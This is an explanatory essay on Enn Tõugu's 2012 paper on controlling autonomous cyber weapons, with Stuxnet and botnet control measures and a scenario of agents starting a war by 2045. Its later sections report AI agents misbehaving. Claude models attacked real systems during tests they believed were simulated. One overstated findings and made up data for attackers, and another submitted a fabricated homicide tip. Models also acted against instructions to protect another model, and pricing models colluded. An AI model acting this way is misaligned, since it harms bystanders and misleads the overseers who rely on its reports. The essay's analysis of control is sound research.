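# Enn Tõugu's "Command and Control of Cyber Weapons" (2012) and the control of autonomous software weapons

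## The 2012 paper, its author and its terms

A cyber weapon is software built or used to damage, disrupt or take over computer systems in a conflict. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that attacked the control equipment of uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. In *Command and control of cyber weapons* (2012), the Estonian computer scientist Enn Tõugu, who published in English as Enn Tyugu, asked whether the people who launch such a weapon can keep control of it once the software makes its own decisions. He answered that software becomes harder to control as it becomes more intelligent. He added that it is "practically impossible" to show that intelligent cyber weapons are safe for their own users through formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

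Tõugu presented the paper at the fourth International Conference on Cyber Conflict, which NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence held in Tallinn on 5–8 June 2012. The centre's announcement, *4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, gave the theme as military and paramilitary activities in cyberspace, with one track for law and policy and another for technical work. The paper fills pages 333–343 of the proceedings. It is a conceptual analysis in which Tõugu reasoned from definitions, a few known pieces of malicious software and an imagined future that ends in 2045, without experiments or measurements.

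The press reported the talk in stronger terms than the paper uses. AFP's *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* (2012), dated 7 June, opened with the claim that a new generation of weapons could arrive soon and be "virtually unstoppable". Tõugu's quoted words are milder. He said that such weapons might be "hard to control" and that defensive programs that act independently might one day start a cyber conflict. In the paper, that last possibility appears only in the closing scenario, which Tõugu calls rather extreme. Kenneth Geers, a US cyber defence expert, had different priorities and told the audience of some 400 that propaganda was still the most powerful weapon in cyberspace.

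### A builder of intelligent software

Tõugu (1935–2020) spent much of his career building the kind of software that his 2012 paper warned about. Krayneva, Meriste and Sanborn (2023), in *Enn Tyugu*, count him among the pioneers of informatics in Estonia and describe his career against the background of war, deportation and Soviet rule. In the 1960s he worked on an early Estonian minicomputer. According to Academia Europaea's *Enn Tõugu*, he headed the software department at the Estonian academy's Institute of Cybernetics from 1976, was deputy director of START, the Soviet project for a new generation of computers, from 1986 to 1989, and then spent eight years as professor of software engineering at KTH in Stockholm. The profile dates his advisory post at the NATO centre from 2007, a year before the centre was officially founded. Tallinn University of Technology remembers him as the founder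 of Estonian computer science.

Two earlier papers are directly relevant to the 2012 paper. Tyugu and Addibpour's *Declarative Reflection Tools for Agent Shells* (1996) presents tools that give a program an explicit description of itself, which the program can use to infer its next actions and their consequences. The tools ran on NUT, a programming system that could assemble programs automatically from stored knowledge. In 2012 Tõugu cited this work as an example of how an autonomous weapon might plan.

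The other paper is *Artificial intelligence in cyber defense* (2011), which Tõugu gave at the previous year's conference. He argued that people cannot handle the speed and volume of data in network defence without considerable automation, and that programs with fixed rules cannot keep up with constantly changing attacks. His survey of the field found useful applications already in use, mainly neural networks that guard the edge of a network, and he concluded that many defence problems could be solved only with AI. He did not retract this in 2012, and together the two papers pose a dilemma. Defenders need intelligent software, but its intelligence makes it hard to command. In *Emerging Threats in Cyber Space*, the abstract of a talk from the same period, Tõugu extended the forecast to attackers, calling it "highly probable" that a future cyber weapon would be an autonomous agent with some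 ability to plan.

### Command and control as a loop

Command and control, or C2, means setting a force's aims and limits, watching what happens and correcting it. Tõugu notes that the term is commonly understood to cover only people directing other people. He wanted to extend it to weapons that plan their own actions. He draws C2 as a loop borrowed from control theory, in which control shapes behaviour, behaviour has effects, the effects yield information about the situation, and that information goes back to control.

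Tõugu's source for the human side, Alberts and Hayes's *Understanding Command and Control* (2006), explains such a loop with a thermostat. Somebody picks a temperature, which is command. The thermostat turns that choice into switching rules, which is control. The heater and the air conditioner act, and a thermometer reports the result. Alberts and Hayes write the room's temperature as

$$T(t) = T(t-\Delta t) + \partial(t-\Delta t)$$

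where ∂ is the warmth gained or lost since the last reading, given the machinery, the previous temperature and the conditions in and around the room. A thermometer can check the result, so the loop needs no judgement once somebody has chosen the target. Then they change the aim from a temperature to the comfort of the people in the room. No instrument measures comfort. The designer has to combine several physical readings, watch for sweating and chattering teeth, or ask the occupants.

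Tõugu writes that in classical control the situation is usually a set of values from sensors, whereas understanding a military situation "may be a very complex intellectual problem". Feeding information about the situation back to the controller is therefore the hardest part of the control loop to automate, even without enemy interference.

Tõugu also takes from Alberts and Hayes a list of what C2 consists of:

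- setting the intent, meaning the goal of the operation
- assigning roles: who does what, and who works with whom
- laying down rules and constraints
- monitoring how the situation develops and how far the work has got
- inspiring and motivating people, and winning their trust
- training and educating them
- provisioning, which means finding and allocating resources

Tõugu says that human factors play an essential role here, but he does not consider which items on the list could be applied to a program. Alberts and Hayes's explanations of the items make this possible. Roles can become access permissions and message routes, rules and constraints can become conditions in the code, and provisioning can become an allotment of machines and bandwidth. Monitoring can become automatic measurement, within the limits of what sensors pick up. Training has a rough counterpart in testing and updating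 a program, but inspiration and motivation have no counterpart. Trust still applies, but only as people's trust in the program. Alberts and Hayes count equipment and systems among the things that members of a force may or may not trust.

Intent is the difficult item. A program can easily store a goal, but for Alberts and Hayes a statement of intent means little unless it also covers how much risk is acceptable. In their view, a commander can leave that unsaid only if education, training and doctrine have already taught it and the situation is normal. An officer can fill the gaps in a terse order from years of shared schooling. The software of 2012 had no such background, so it had only the limits that someone had written down.

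Alberts and Hayes also use intent to distinguish command from control. Once an operation is under way, changes to roles, resources and constraints count as control, while a change of intent counts as command. By that standard, a weapon that revises its plan is still exercising control, but one that sets itself new goals, as the agents in Tõugu's closing scenario do, has taken over part of command.

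### Golden Cash: machines that only obey

Tõugu's example of existing C2 over software is Golden Cash, a criminal botnet. A botnet is a set of infected computers controlled remotely. Golden Cash had operated since 2008 when the security company Finjan exposed it in June 2009. Partners supplied infected computers to its marketplace, which sold them in batches of 1,000. Finjan (2009) stressed that the same machines were resold repeatedly, which turned a hacked PC from a one-time source of profit into a lasting asset.

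Route Fifty's *Trading platform professionalizes creation, buying and selling of malicious botnets* (2009) reports that Golden Cash paid its suppliers 5 to 100 dollars per 1,000 bots, depending on where the infected computers were. Tõugu slightly misstates this, giving those sums as the price to buyers and saying it was set automatically according to the buyer's location. A thousand Australian machines earned the supplier 100 dollars and cost the next buyer 500. The figures were 50 and 120 dollars for American machines, and 5 and 25 dollars for machines in Asian countries.

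The slip does not affect his point, which is that the bots themselves had little to do. Each one reported to a central server and carried out the instructions it received. When a buyer's software was in place, the server received a notice and charged the buyer's account, and the computer could return to the pool for the next customer. Information flowed both ways, so the loop was complete, but the bots sent back little more than whether the software was installed. The buyers decided the purpose, and no bot had to interpret anything.

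Infected computers that simply follow a server's commands will keep doing so if someone else takes over the server. In 2011 the FBI and the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit that maintains internet software, took over the servers of another botnet, Coreflood, under a court order and sent the infected computers a command to shut down. Tõugu cites the case as a sign of how easily such servers can be taken over. He also noted that newer botnets were replacing the single server with a hierarchy or with peer-to-peer links, both of which require more capable software and more complex cooperation.

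### From bots to agents

Tõugu uses the word "agent" for software with more freedom of action. An agent has at least three properties: it acts on its own initiative (proactivity), it can communicate, and it can make some decisions in response to its surroundings and act on them (reactivity). He traces the idea to the actor model, a scheme for programs that run side by side, which the computer scientist Carl Hewitt proposed in the 1970s. Software engineers usually run agents on special platforms, but Tõugu doesn't require a platform, because some malicious software already had the three properties and moved around networks without one.

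Tõugu admits that his definition is loose. This lets him treat attacking and defending programs, present and future, in one analysis. But the three properties come in degrees, and he offers no scale for them, so his main claim, that more intelligence means less control, compares quantities that the paper doesn't measure.

Tõugu's leading example of agents in existing malware is Stuxnet, which he treats as two autonomous agents. One delivered the attack by infecting control software very selectively, and the other, the payload, stealthily attacked a particular type of Siemens industrial controller. He considers them agents because they examined their environment to select a target, planned actions, took the initiative and behaved differently depending on the time. "Planned" is generous, since Stuxnet's developers had decided in advance which equipment it would act on and what it would do there.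 The example shows how little a program must do to count as an agent. For the kind of agent that worries him, Tõugu adds two further features.

One of these is reflection. Pattie Maes, who worked on the idea at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defined it as the activity of a computational system "when reasoning about (and by that possibly affecting) itself". Tõugu distinguishes two kinds. In procedural reflection, a program uses data about its own state to change how it runs. Declarative reflection, the subject of his 1996 paper, is more demanding. The agent needs a goal in the form of data and a model of the situation that includes a model of itself. It must also be able to work out from the models a series of actions that leads to the goal.

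The other feature is the beliefs-desires-intentions (BDI) design, which computer scientists adapted from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do. It keeps the agent's picture of the world separate from its planning. Beliefs are that stored picture, which may be wrong, and desires are the states the agent is supposed to bring about. The agent compares the two to derive goals, and the goals it actively pursues are its intentions. For each intention, it takes a plan from a library or constructs a new one. Tõugu warns that these labels are anthropomorphic and cautions against assuming that laws of human behaviour apply to agents.

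Suppose a defensive agent protects a ticket shop's website, which normally gets 2,000 requests a minute, and the latest count is 40,000. The agent's beliefs now include that count and the fact that the agent itself runs on the shop's main server. Its desires include pages that load within two seconds, but they now take nine. The agent derives several goals from this difference, such as reducing the load, finding the source of the traffic and saving records for investigators. Reducing the load has the highest priority and becomes the intention. The library holds two suitable plans, one to inspect every request closely and the other to share the traffic with a spare server. The agent uses reflection to choose between them. Because its model includes its own place on the overloaded machine, it can calculate that close inspection would slow the shop down further. It brings in the spare server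 and measures the loading time again.

Most of this is ordinary programming, and Tõugu calls the implementation of BDI "rather straightforward" apart from the planning. The belief is the weak point in the example, because a sale of tickets for a popular concert could produce the same 40,000 requests as an attack. An agent that mistook the sale for an attack would then choose plans suited to an attack.

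An agent chooses among goals according to its priorities. Agents in 2012 had no emotion-like mechanism for managing these, but Tõugu expected designers to eventually use something comparable to emotions. In his model, a designer sorts an agent's many priorities, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, into a much smaller number of groups, *e*₁ to *e*ₖ. The priorities in each group depend on the agent's state *s* in a similar way, so one function per group, *f*ᵢ(*s*), calculates them all. An "emotion" in this sense is a setting that changes many priorities at once. In the ticket shop, a rise in the alarm level might raise the priority of both "reduce the load" and "block unfamiliar visitors", including visitors who only want a ticket.

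The person in charge of an agent like this has a different job from the operator of Golden Cash. In Tõugu's paper, the commander states the most general goals and gives some initial commands, and the agents then develop the specific goals and the detailed plan themselves. The ticket shop's owner asked for pages that load in two seconds, but may never have considered whether to turn customers away to achieve that.

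## Tõugu's case that intelligent cyber weapons can exceed their orders

Tõugu says an intelligent agent's behaviour is harder to predict than a bot's because the agent works out its own plan from a general goal. He treats this independence as the source of the dangers in commanding such software.

Tõugu could have put the point more strongly. An operator who can list every step in advance needs only a bot that follows instructions. An agent is useful because it can act in situations its commander did not foresee, on networks the commander may never have seen, and at a speed no person can follow. The commander can't write orders for unforeseen situations, so some of the agent's choices will fall outside anything the commander considered. Better engineering may improve those choices, but an agent that couldn't make them would be no more useful than a bot.

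But a commander can control an agent without predicting its every move, as with a capable officer. To show a loss of control, the argument also needs reasons to expect that the agent will sometimes choose what its commander would have forbidden.

### The drone lost over Iran

One of Tõugu's reasons is that an adversary can attack any link in the control loop, for instance by forging a command or falsifying the information that comes back. This risk has little to do with the weapon's intelligence. His example is the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the CIA lost over Iran in late 2011 and that soon appeared almost intact on Iranian television. If Iran captured it, Tõugu wrote, the cause was "obviously" an attack on its command and control. He repeated a suggestion that false GPS data had reached the drone's control system, which would have steered the drone to the wrong place even though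 it was working correctly.

That suggestion came from an unnamed Iranian engineer who spoke to the *Christian Science Monitor*. According to Goldsmith's summary in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011), the engineer said that Iran had cut the drone's communication links and changed its GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, doubted the story, and a US official called it "ludicrous". WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) described the feat as much harder than Iran had made it sound, but not implausible.

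Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who studies GPS spoofing (the broadcasting of counterfeit signals), did not believe the claim, because the drone probably had access to encrypted military signals. But he took the general danger seriously. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) describes how his team took over a small civilian helicopter drone in June 2012, the month of Tõugu's talk. A transmitter on a hilltop half a mile away made the hovering drone's autopilot register a false climb. The autopilot descended to correct it, and a safety pilot took over just before the drone would have hit the ground. The test showed that spoofing can work against a drone that relies on civilian GPS signals, which are unencrypted, but it did not show that Iran had carried out such an attack.

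American investigators suspected a different fault. After a ten-week CIA review, a former intelligence official told Fox News that one of the drone's three main data streams had apparently begun sending bad information to its operator in the United States, who may then have landed it by mistake. The CIA could not reproduce the malfunction, and a congressional official denied any Iranian interference. The cause remains uncertain, so "obviously" was too strong a word. Both accounts blame bad information, which misled the aircraft in the Iranian engineer's version and the operator in the American one. The case supports Tõugu's warning about the links, but because neither account requires an intelligent aircraft, it is not evidence that more intelligence means less control.

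### How a single agent can fail

The failures that Tõugu attributes to the agent's own independence are misinterpretation of commands, misunderstanding of a situation, and "unexpected emotions".

He thought misread commands might be the most common of these and, in principle, the easiest to avoid. If commands are messages in a fixed format, computer scientists have methods for checking the protocol, although the work is complicated. A richer language lets the commander say more, but the agent can then interpret an order in more than one way. An agent ordered to "protect the payment server" might block suspicious traffic, or it might disconnect the server from the network, which would stop attacks but also prevent customers from paying. Tõugu advised keeping the language as simple as possible, but people now give AI agents orders in everyday English.

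Misunderstanding of a situation is harder to avoid, because cyberspace contains many different operating systems, platforms and protocols that the agent's designers may not know. An agent can interpret its order correctly and still act wrongly because it has misjudged its environment.

This happened in 2026 to Claude, a family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic. During hacking exercises before release, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million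 transcripts to find four models*. BTW Media notes that Anthropic found no evidence that any model had invented a goal. The models were pursuing the exercise that people had set them, but outside the environment those people intended. Tõugu's suggestion that designers restrict an agent to known platforms would have helped little, since Anthropic thought that the models were already in a closed environment.

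"Unexpected emotions" is a forecast, since the agents of 2012 had only ordinary priorities. Tõugu gives a simple example of a mistake, in which a false alarm makes an agent set a wrong priority, and compares it to a person panicking. Because his scheme uses one function for each group of priorities, a single false alarm could raise every priority in a group at once.

Suppose that the ticket shop's agent has *n* = 40 priorities in *k* = 4 groups. Tõugu does not specify the functions, so let each priority equal its resting value *b* multiplied by the function for its group:

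$$p_j = b_j \, f_i(s)$$

Twelve of the priorities belong to an alarm group with the function 1 + 2*a*, where *a* is the agent's alarm level, from 0 to 1. The priority of keeping ticket sales open belongs to a service group, whose function stays at 1. When a faulty sensor reports a break-in, *a* jumps from 0 to 0.9. The alarm function rises from 1 to 2.8, which raises all twelve priorities in its group, including the three in this table.

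| Priority | Group | Before the false alarm | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep ticket sales open | Service | 50 | 50 |
| Disable the suspected source | Alarm | 25 | 70 |
| Block unfamiliar visitors | Alarm | 20 | 56 |
| Cut links to partner sites | Alarm | 15 | 42 |

Before the alarm, keeping ticket sales open outranked the other three. Afterwards, the agent ranks it below striking at the suspected source, which may be an innocent company's computer, and below blocking new customers. If the designer had connected the sensor only to blocking new customers, the priority of blocking would still have reached 56, but the priority of the strike would have stayed at 25. Tõugu adds that groups might influence one another, which could make matters worse. If alarm also lowered the service function to 1 − 0.5*a*, the priority of keeping sales open would fall to 27.5, and even cutting links to partner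 sites would outrank it.

Grouping the priorities does make the agent's behaviour easier to anticipate. If each of the 40 priorities could only be high or low, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. If the priorities in each of the four groups changed together, there would be 2⁴, or 16. Tõugu worried that nobody could easily foresee every combination of priorities. His own model would reduce that problem but make each mistake larger.

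He seems to have put less weight on emotions soon afterwards. In the abstract of *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons* (2013), a follow-up presented in San Diego, he names only misunderstood commands and misinterpreted situations as causes of wrong behaviour. He may have left out emotions because the follow-up analyses known cases of misbehaving cyber weapons, and no known weapon had emotion-like priorities that could go wrong. Both papers reach the same main conclusion, that more intelligent software will be harder to control.

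### Agents that work together

Tõugu expected that agents in cyber operations would come to work mainly in teams. The commander would give the team a general goal, and the agents would negotiate among themselves and produce complex joint behaviour to reach it. The commander would then have less strict control over each agent. For example, if two agents have agreed that one will watch the network while the other repairs a server, a commander who does not know about the agreement may reassign the first agent and leave the repair unguarded.

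The number of possible groups also grows very quickly as agents are added. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 different groups of two or more. Most of these groups would never matter, but no commander could check each one for danger.

Tõugu particularly feared unwanted coalitions, in which agents cooperate without any commander's order and humans can observe only part of their communication. He says this can happen if agents have too much autonomy in making decisions. That explanation is incomplete, because agents would need something to gain from cooperating as well as the opportunity to do it, especially if they belong to rival countries.

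An economics experiment suggests one answer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had AI models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They told each model to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. They did not ask for collusion, and the models could not message each other. The models still set prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the instructions' wording affected how high the prices went.

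The pricing models didn't need goals of their own to arrive at high prices, because high prices served the goal each already had. Similarly, two attacking agents from different countries, hidden in the same network, might each find that leaving the other alone was the best way to stay hidden. That would be a modest unwanted coalition, though neither agent would have disobeyed anyone. However, an attacker and a defender usually lack the obvious shared gain that shops get from high prices.

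### The war of 2045

In Tõugu's closing scenario, attackers have by 2030 developed Stuxnet into a weapon that works against many kinds of industrial control system, as long as they know the system's design. Botnets have become armies of fairly intelligent agents, which do great harm to countries' infrastructure until the defenders build teams of agents too. The defending agents have the advantage of good communications, while the attacking agents have to operate by stealth on hostile networks. To improve the defence further, developers give their agents more autonomy, including the ability to set new goals. Most users find this very convenient and pay less attention to security.

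By 2045 the agents have consciousness and desires of their own, and something like emotions controls their priorities. They start a cyber conflict themselves. Everyone knows at once which country the defending agents belong to, but the attackers appear to be a coalition from several countries, and it takes a lot of diplomacy to clarify what happened.

Tõugu writes in the story that the danger lay less in the weapons' intelligence than in their "willingness (and ability) to pursue their own goals", which fits badly with the paper's main conclusion. In the story, developers deliberately gave the defending agents the ability to set goals because it was useful. A weapon could be very good at planning without that ability. On this reading, the scenario is a warning about a design choice, and intelligence matters mainly because it makes that choice tempting and its results dangerous.

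Tõugu adapted the scenario from his companion paper *When computers become too smart* (2012), whose library record lists "technological singularity" among its keywords. The term usually refers to a point at which machine intelligence outgrows human understanding or control. He called the companion paper's scenarios possible but "not very probable". In the abstract of *Emerging Threats in Cyber Space*, he bases a similar scenario on the assumptions that computing will move from processing data to processing knowledge and that computer intelligence will grow along the same path as hardware performance. The second assumption is central to the scenario, and it too depends on a measure of intelligence that Tõugu does not supply.

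Tõugu left artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can understand the world in general, out of his scenario. He said hopes for such software rested on unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from data that no person has labelled. He saw "no signs" that this would lead to general understanding in the foreseeable future. That forecast was wrong. Today's language models get most of their knowledge from unlabelled text, and by 2026 they could carry out long tasks in many fields, including finding and exploiting flaws in software. General ability therefore arrived well before 2030, though there is much weaker evidence for the independent desires in his scenario.

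### Errors, unwanted means and an agent's own goals

An agent can exceed its orders by making an error, by pursuing its assigned goal through means its commander would reject, or by acting on a goal of its own. Only the third matches the scenario of 2045, and most recent incidents with AI agents are of the first two kinds.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation close to the kind Tõugu had predicted. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the step from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.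 In Alberts and Hayes's terms, the attackers kept command but delegated much of the control to Claude.

Claude did not exceed its orders, but it often misinformed the attackers. It overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported passwords that did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information, so the attackers had to check its reports. An operator who spends ten minutes approving four hours of work knows little about that work except what the agent has reported, so such errors weaken human command even when the agent is following its orders.

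The attackers also deceived Claude. They posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. For Anthropic, which trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, this was a loss of control because Claude was misled about the situation, even though the attackers' command of Claude looks fairly successful.

A false police tip in July 2026 is a better example of unwanted means. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used the tip form to write that it might have information, and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its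 Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

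This case does not clearly fit any of the failures Tõugu lists. There is no sign that the model misread a command, and it had found a task to perform, as its instructions required. It missed a part of the commander's intent that nobody had written down, because no human assistant would need to be told not to invent evidence in a murder case. Anthropic disclosed the tip in October 2026 along with other incidents in which Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

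Anthropic reported a similar tendency in Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. In its risk report, the company wrote that the model had been willing to take misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what people want from it, to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals". A weapon with this tendency could do serious harm while pursuing only its assigned mission.

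The closest evidence for agents having goals of their own comes from experiments. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes scenarios in which a model follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. Protecting another model resembles a small unwanted coalition. But a motive that appears in a test scenario is far from a lasting aim that an agent pursues across tasks, and further still from one that several agents share and are ready to fight for. One troubling difference from Tõugu's story is that the motives in these scenarios ran against people's instructions, whereas his developers deliberately added the ability to set goals and could have left it out.

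## Whether built-in limits and testing can keep such weapons under control

Tõugu proposed ways to keep intelligent cyber weapons under control rather than telling armies to give them up. He described most of these measures in a sentence or two and tested none of them. They include at least one remedy for every problem he raised except unexpected emotions.

| Problem | Tõugu's remedy |
|---|---|
| An agent misreads a command | A verified command language, kept as simple as possible |
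| An agent misunderstands its situation | Operation only on known platforms; situation awareness that designers verify or at least test carefully |
| A team of agents does harm or forms an unwanted coalition | Strict constraints on behaviour, comparable to Asimov's laws of robotics |
| A commander has to stop agents in an emergency | Built-in backdoors and forced destruction; control messages broadcast to many agents at once |
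| Agents lose contact with their commander | Self-destruction after some time without messages |

### Commands, surroundings and emergency stops

Most of these remedies have drawbacks that Tõugu does not discuss. A simple command language is hard to combine with the general goals that he expects commanders to set. Designers could easily verify a language with four messages: start, stop, report and block this address. But the owner of the ticket shop could not use it to say "keep sales open unless customers' payments are at risk". If the language were rich enough to express that order, verifying the protocol would show that the message arrives intact, but not that the agent applies "at risk" as the owner intended.

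Restricting agents to known platforms suits a defender, who chose the equipment and can keep a list of it. An attacker works on a network that the enemy designed and can change quickly, so the restriction would limit an attacking agent to targets that its makers had already studied, as Stuxnet's makers had apparently studied theirs. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) suggests that they first obtained the plant's design documents and then built a replica of its control equipment for testing. Symantec estimated that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months.

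Where designers cannot verify an agent's situation awareness, Tõugu wants them to test it carefully. Statistics limit what they can learn this way. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a harmful mistake. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate *p* that still fits this record is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a harmful mistake, the agent could still make one in every 1,000 decisions, or about ten in an operation with 10,000 decisions. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real operation, which nobody can ensure for a network they have never seen.

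A backdoor, a hidden way into a program, would let a commander stop an agent that no longer responds to ordinary orders, but the enemy could look for it too. The Coreflood computers obeyed the FBI's shutdown command because it came from their usual servers, and a weapon with the same design would obey an enemy who captured its server. Digital signatures would help, because the agent could then reject any order not signed with the commander's secret key. But an enemy who stole the key could disable every agent with one message.

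An emergency message also has to reach the agent. In *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*, Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013) describe a working example in Flame, malware identified in 2012, whose servers could send a "kill module" that wiped it from an infected computer. Stuxnet's makers could not count on such a link because the computer they most needed to reach probably had no outward internet connection. Symantec explains that they therefore put everything required for the sabotage into the program itself. If Stuxnet had followed Tõugu's rule that an agent should destroy itself after losing contact, it might have deleted itself just as it got close to its target.

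The same rule creates a weakness for a defender, since an attacker could disarm the defending agents by jamming their communications until they destroy themselves. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a minute. If it destroys itself after 30 minutes of silence, it can take 3,000 actions without supervision. A limit of five minutes reduces this to 500, but then the attacker needs to jam the link for only five minutes. A less drastic rule would have the agent limit itself to a few safe actions, such as continuing to block known attackers, until contact returned.

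### Asimov's laws and constraints that a program can check

In the 1940s, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented three laws for his robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. Tõugu thought that laws of this kind could make teams of agents safer, but he warned that although they are easy to state, implementing them "requires more effort than one may expect".

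A weapon's commander wants some damage, so a ban on all harm would not work. The constraint would have to be narrower, such as "do not harm a hospital". To follow it, the agent must recognise a hospital's computers, which may look like any other office's, and predict that disabling a particular power controller will cut off the hospital's electricity. If its information about the network is wrong, it could harm a hospital even while applying the rule correctly. An agent needs only a working clock to follow a constraint such as "stop on 24 June". Built-in limits are therefore most promising where a program can check them without much interpretation.

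### Stuxnet's controls

Fanelli of US Cyber Command and Conti of the US Military Academy at West Point presented a much more optimistic view at the conference where Tõugu spoke. In *A Methodology for Cyber Operations Targeting and Control of Collateral Damage* (2012), they rejected the "conventional wisdom" that confining a cyber attack to its target is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

In their method, planners list the effects a weapon is likely to have, how directly each one could harm people or property, and how long it would last. They then describe the target by its location, function and owner, and look for features the weapon can check before it acts. The more severe and widespread the possible effects, the more precise these control measures must be. If the measures are inadequate, planners add others, wait for better tools or choose a different way to reach the military objective.

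Fanelli and Conti applied the method to Stuxnet. On most Windows computers, Stuxnet did little except try to spread. It searched for the Siemens software that engineers use to manage industrial controllers, and then for one model of controller with a particular communications module. The controller had to be connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of electric motors) made by either an Iranian or a Finnish company. The sabotage began only after the equipment had run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for 12.8 days, a pattern that fits centrifuges enriching uranium.

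Other measures limited Stuxnet's spread. A copy on a USB stick was supposed to delete itself after infecting three computers, and the program stopped spreading if the computer's clock showed a date after 24 June 2012. Stuxnet also tried to contact a server through which its makers could track, modify or disable it.

Fanelli and Conti concede that Stuxnet spread rather indiscriminately, but they judge that its physical sabotage was discriminate and that the risk to other facilities was proportionate to the military aim. They also note that its makers probably included the controls as much for stealth as to protect bystanders. That motive does not make the controls less effective, but the makers might have dropped them if stealth had required something else.

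Fanelli and Conti's table lists no control measure that identified the target's owner. Stuxnet checked what the equipment was and how it ran, and its makers relied on the combination being rare. A second enrichment plant with the same equipment would have met every condition. Fanelli and Conti acknowledge this risk and consider it acceptable.

### Limits that failed

A year later, Fanelli and Conti, with David Raymond and Tom Cross, published the survey that describes Flame's kill module. It covers 18 pieces of malware, from the Elk Cloner virus of 1982 to Flame, and shows that control measures are almost as old as malware. Raymond and colleagues considered Stuxnet one of the most tightly controlled examples ever discovered, but they reported that two of its limits, deletion from a USB stick after three infections and self-deletion after 21 days, were "non-functional".

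Their source for this is *Stuxnet*, an October 2010 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier. He wrote that the program did not follow either limit and wondered whether its makers had made a programming mistake or left a feature switched off. Symantec's analysis of the code instead describes the three-infection limit as working code that depended on a setting, and the 21 days as a condition for copying Stuxnet to a new USB stick, not as a trigger for self-deletion. "Non-functional" may therefore be too strong, although a setting that the makers had switched off would fit both accounts.

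Even a working limit of three computers per USB stick would not have contained Stuxnet. If each newly infected computer passes the program to one new stick, and each stick infects three computers before its copy deletes itself, new infections triple with each generation. Starting from one stick, they reach 59,049 in the tenth generation. Stuxnet could also spread through local networks without a stick. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran.

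Stuxnet's makers apparently accepted this to gain reach. eWeek's *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware* explains that they designed it to spread on its own so that it could enter sensitive networks that had no internet connection. The researcher Roel Schouwenberg told eWeek that Stuxnet was "autonomous", unlike Flame and the related spying program Duqu, and that its makers had been more aggressive.

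The checks on the sabotage worked much better. In his 2010 essay, Schneier wrote that Stuxnet had infected over 50,000 Windows computers, while Siemens had reported 14 infected control systems. He knew of no physical damage. Raymond and colleagues also concluded that Stuxnet was inert on equipment that did not match its conditions. Owners outside Iran still had to pay to remove it, but the evidence supports Fanelli and Conti's main claim about the payload.

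The Morris worm shows how a designer can deliberately undermine a limit. Robert Tappan Morris released this self-copying program in November 1988. It normally checked whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, left it alone. But Morris programmed it to skip the check one time in seven, which made the worm harder to eradicate. If each copy reached seven infected computers in an hour, it would add one extra copy on average. The total would then double every hour, and one copy would become 1,024 after ten hours. The real worm overloaded much of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Raymond and colleagues blame incomplete testing and Morris's poor understanding of how fast the worm would spread.

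Defenders can also exploit a control measure once they know about it. Code Red, a 2001 worm, did not infect computers that contained a file called "notworm", so anyone could protect a computer by creating that file. Raymond and colleagues add that very specific checks can reveal a weapon's target or origin.

Gauss, a program from 2012, avoided part of this problem with encryption. It calculated a key from an infected computer's folder path and installed software, then tried to decrypt its payload with that key. On the wrong computer the key would not work, and neither the computer nor anyone studying the program could read the payload. This is a stronger barrier than an ordinary check because an error elsewhere in the program cannot simply bypass it. But the makers had to know the target's configuration exactly. Raymond and colleagues write that control over malware is "only as good as the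 intelligence informing its development".

### Limits on an agent that plans

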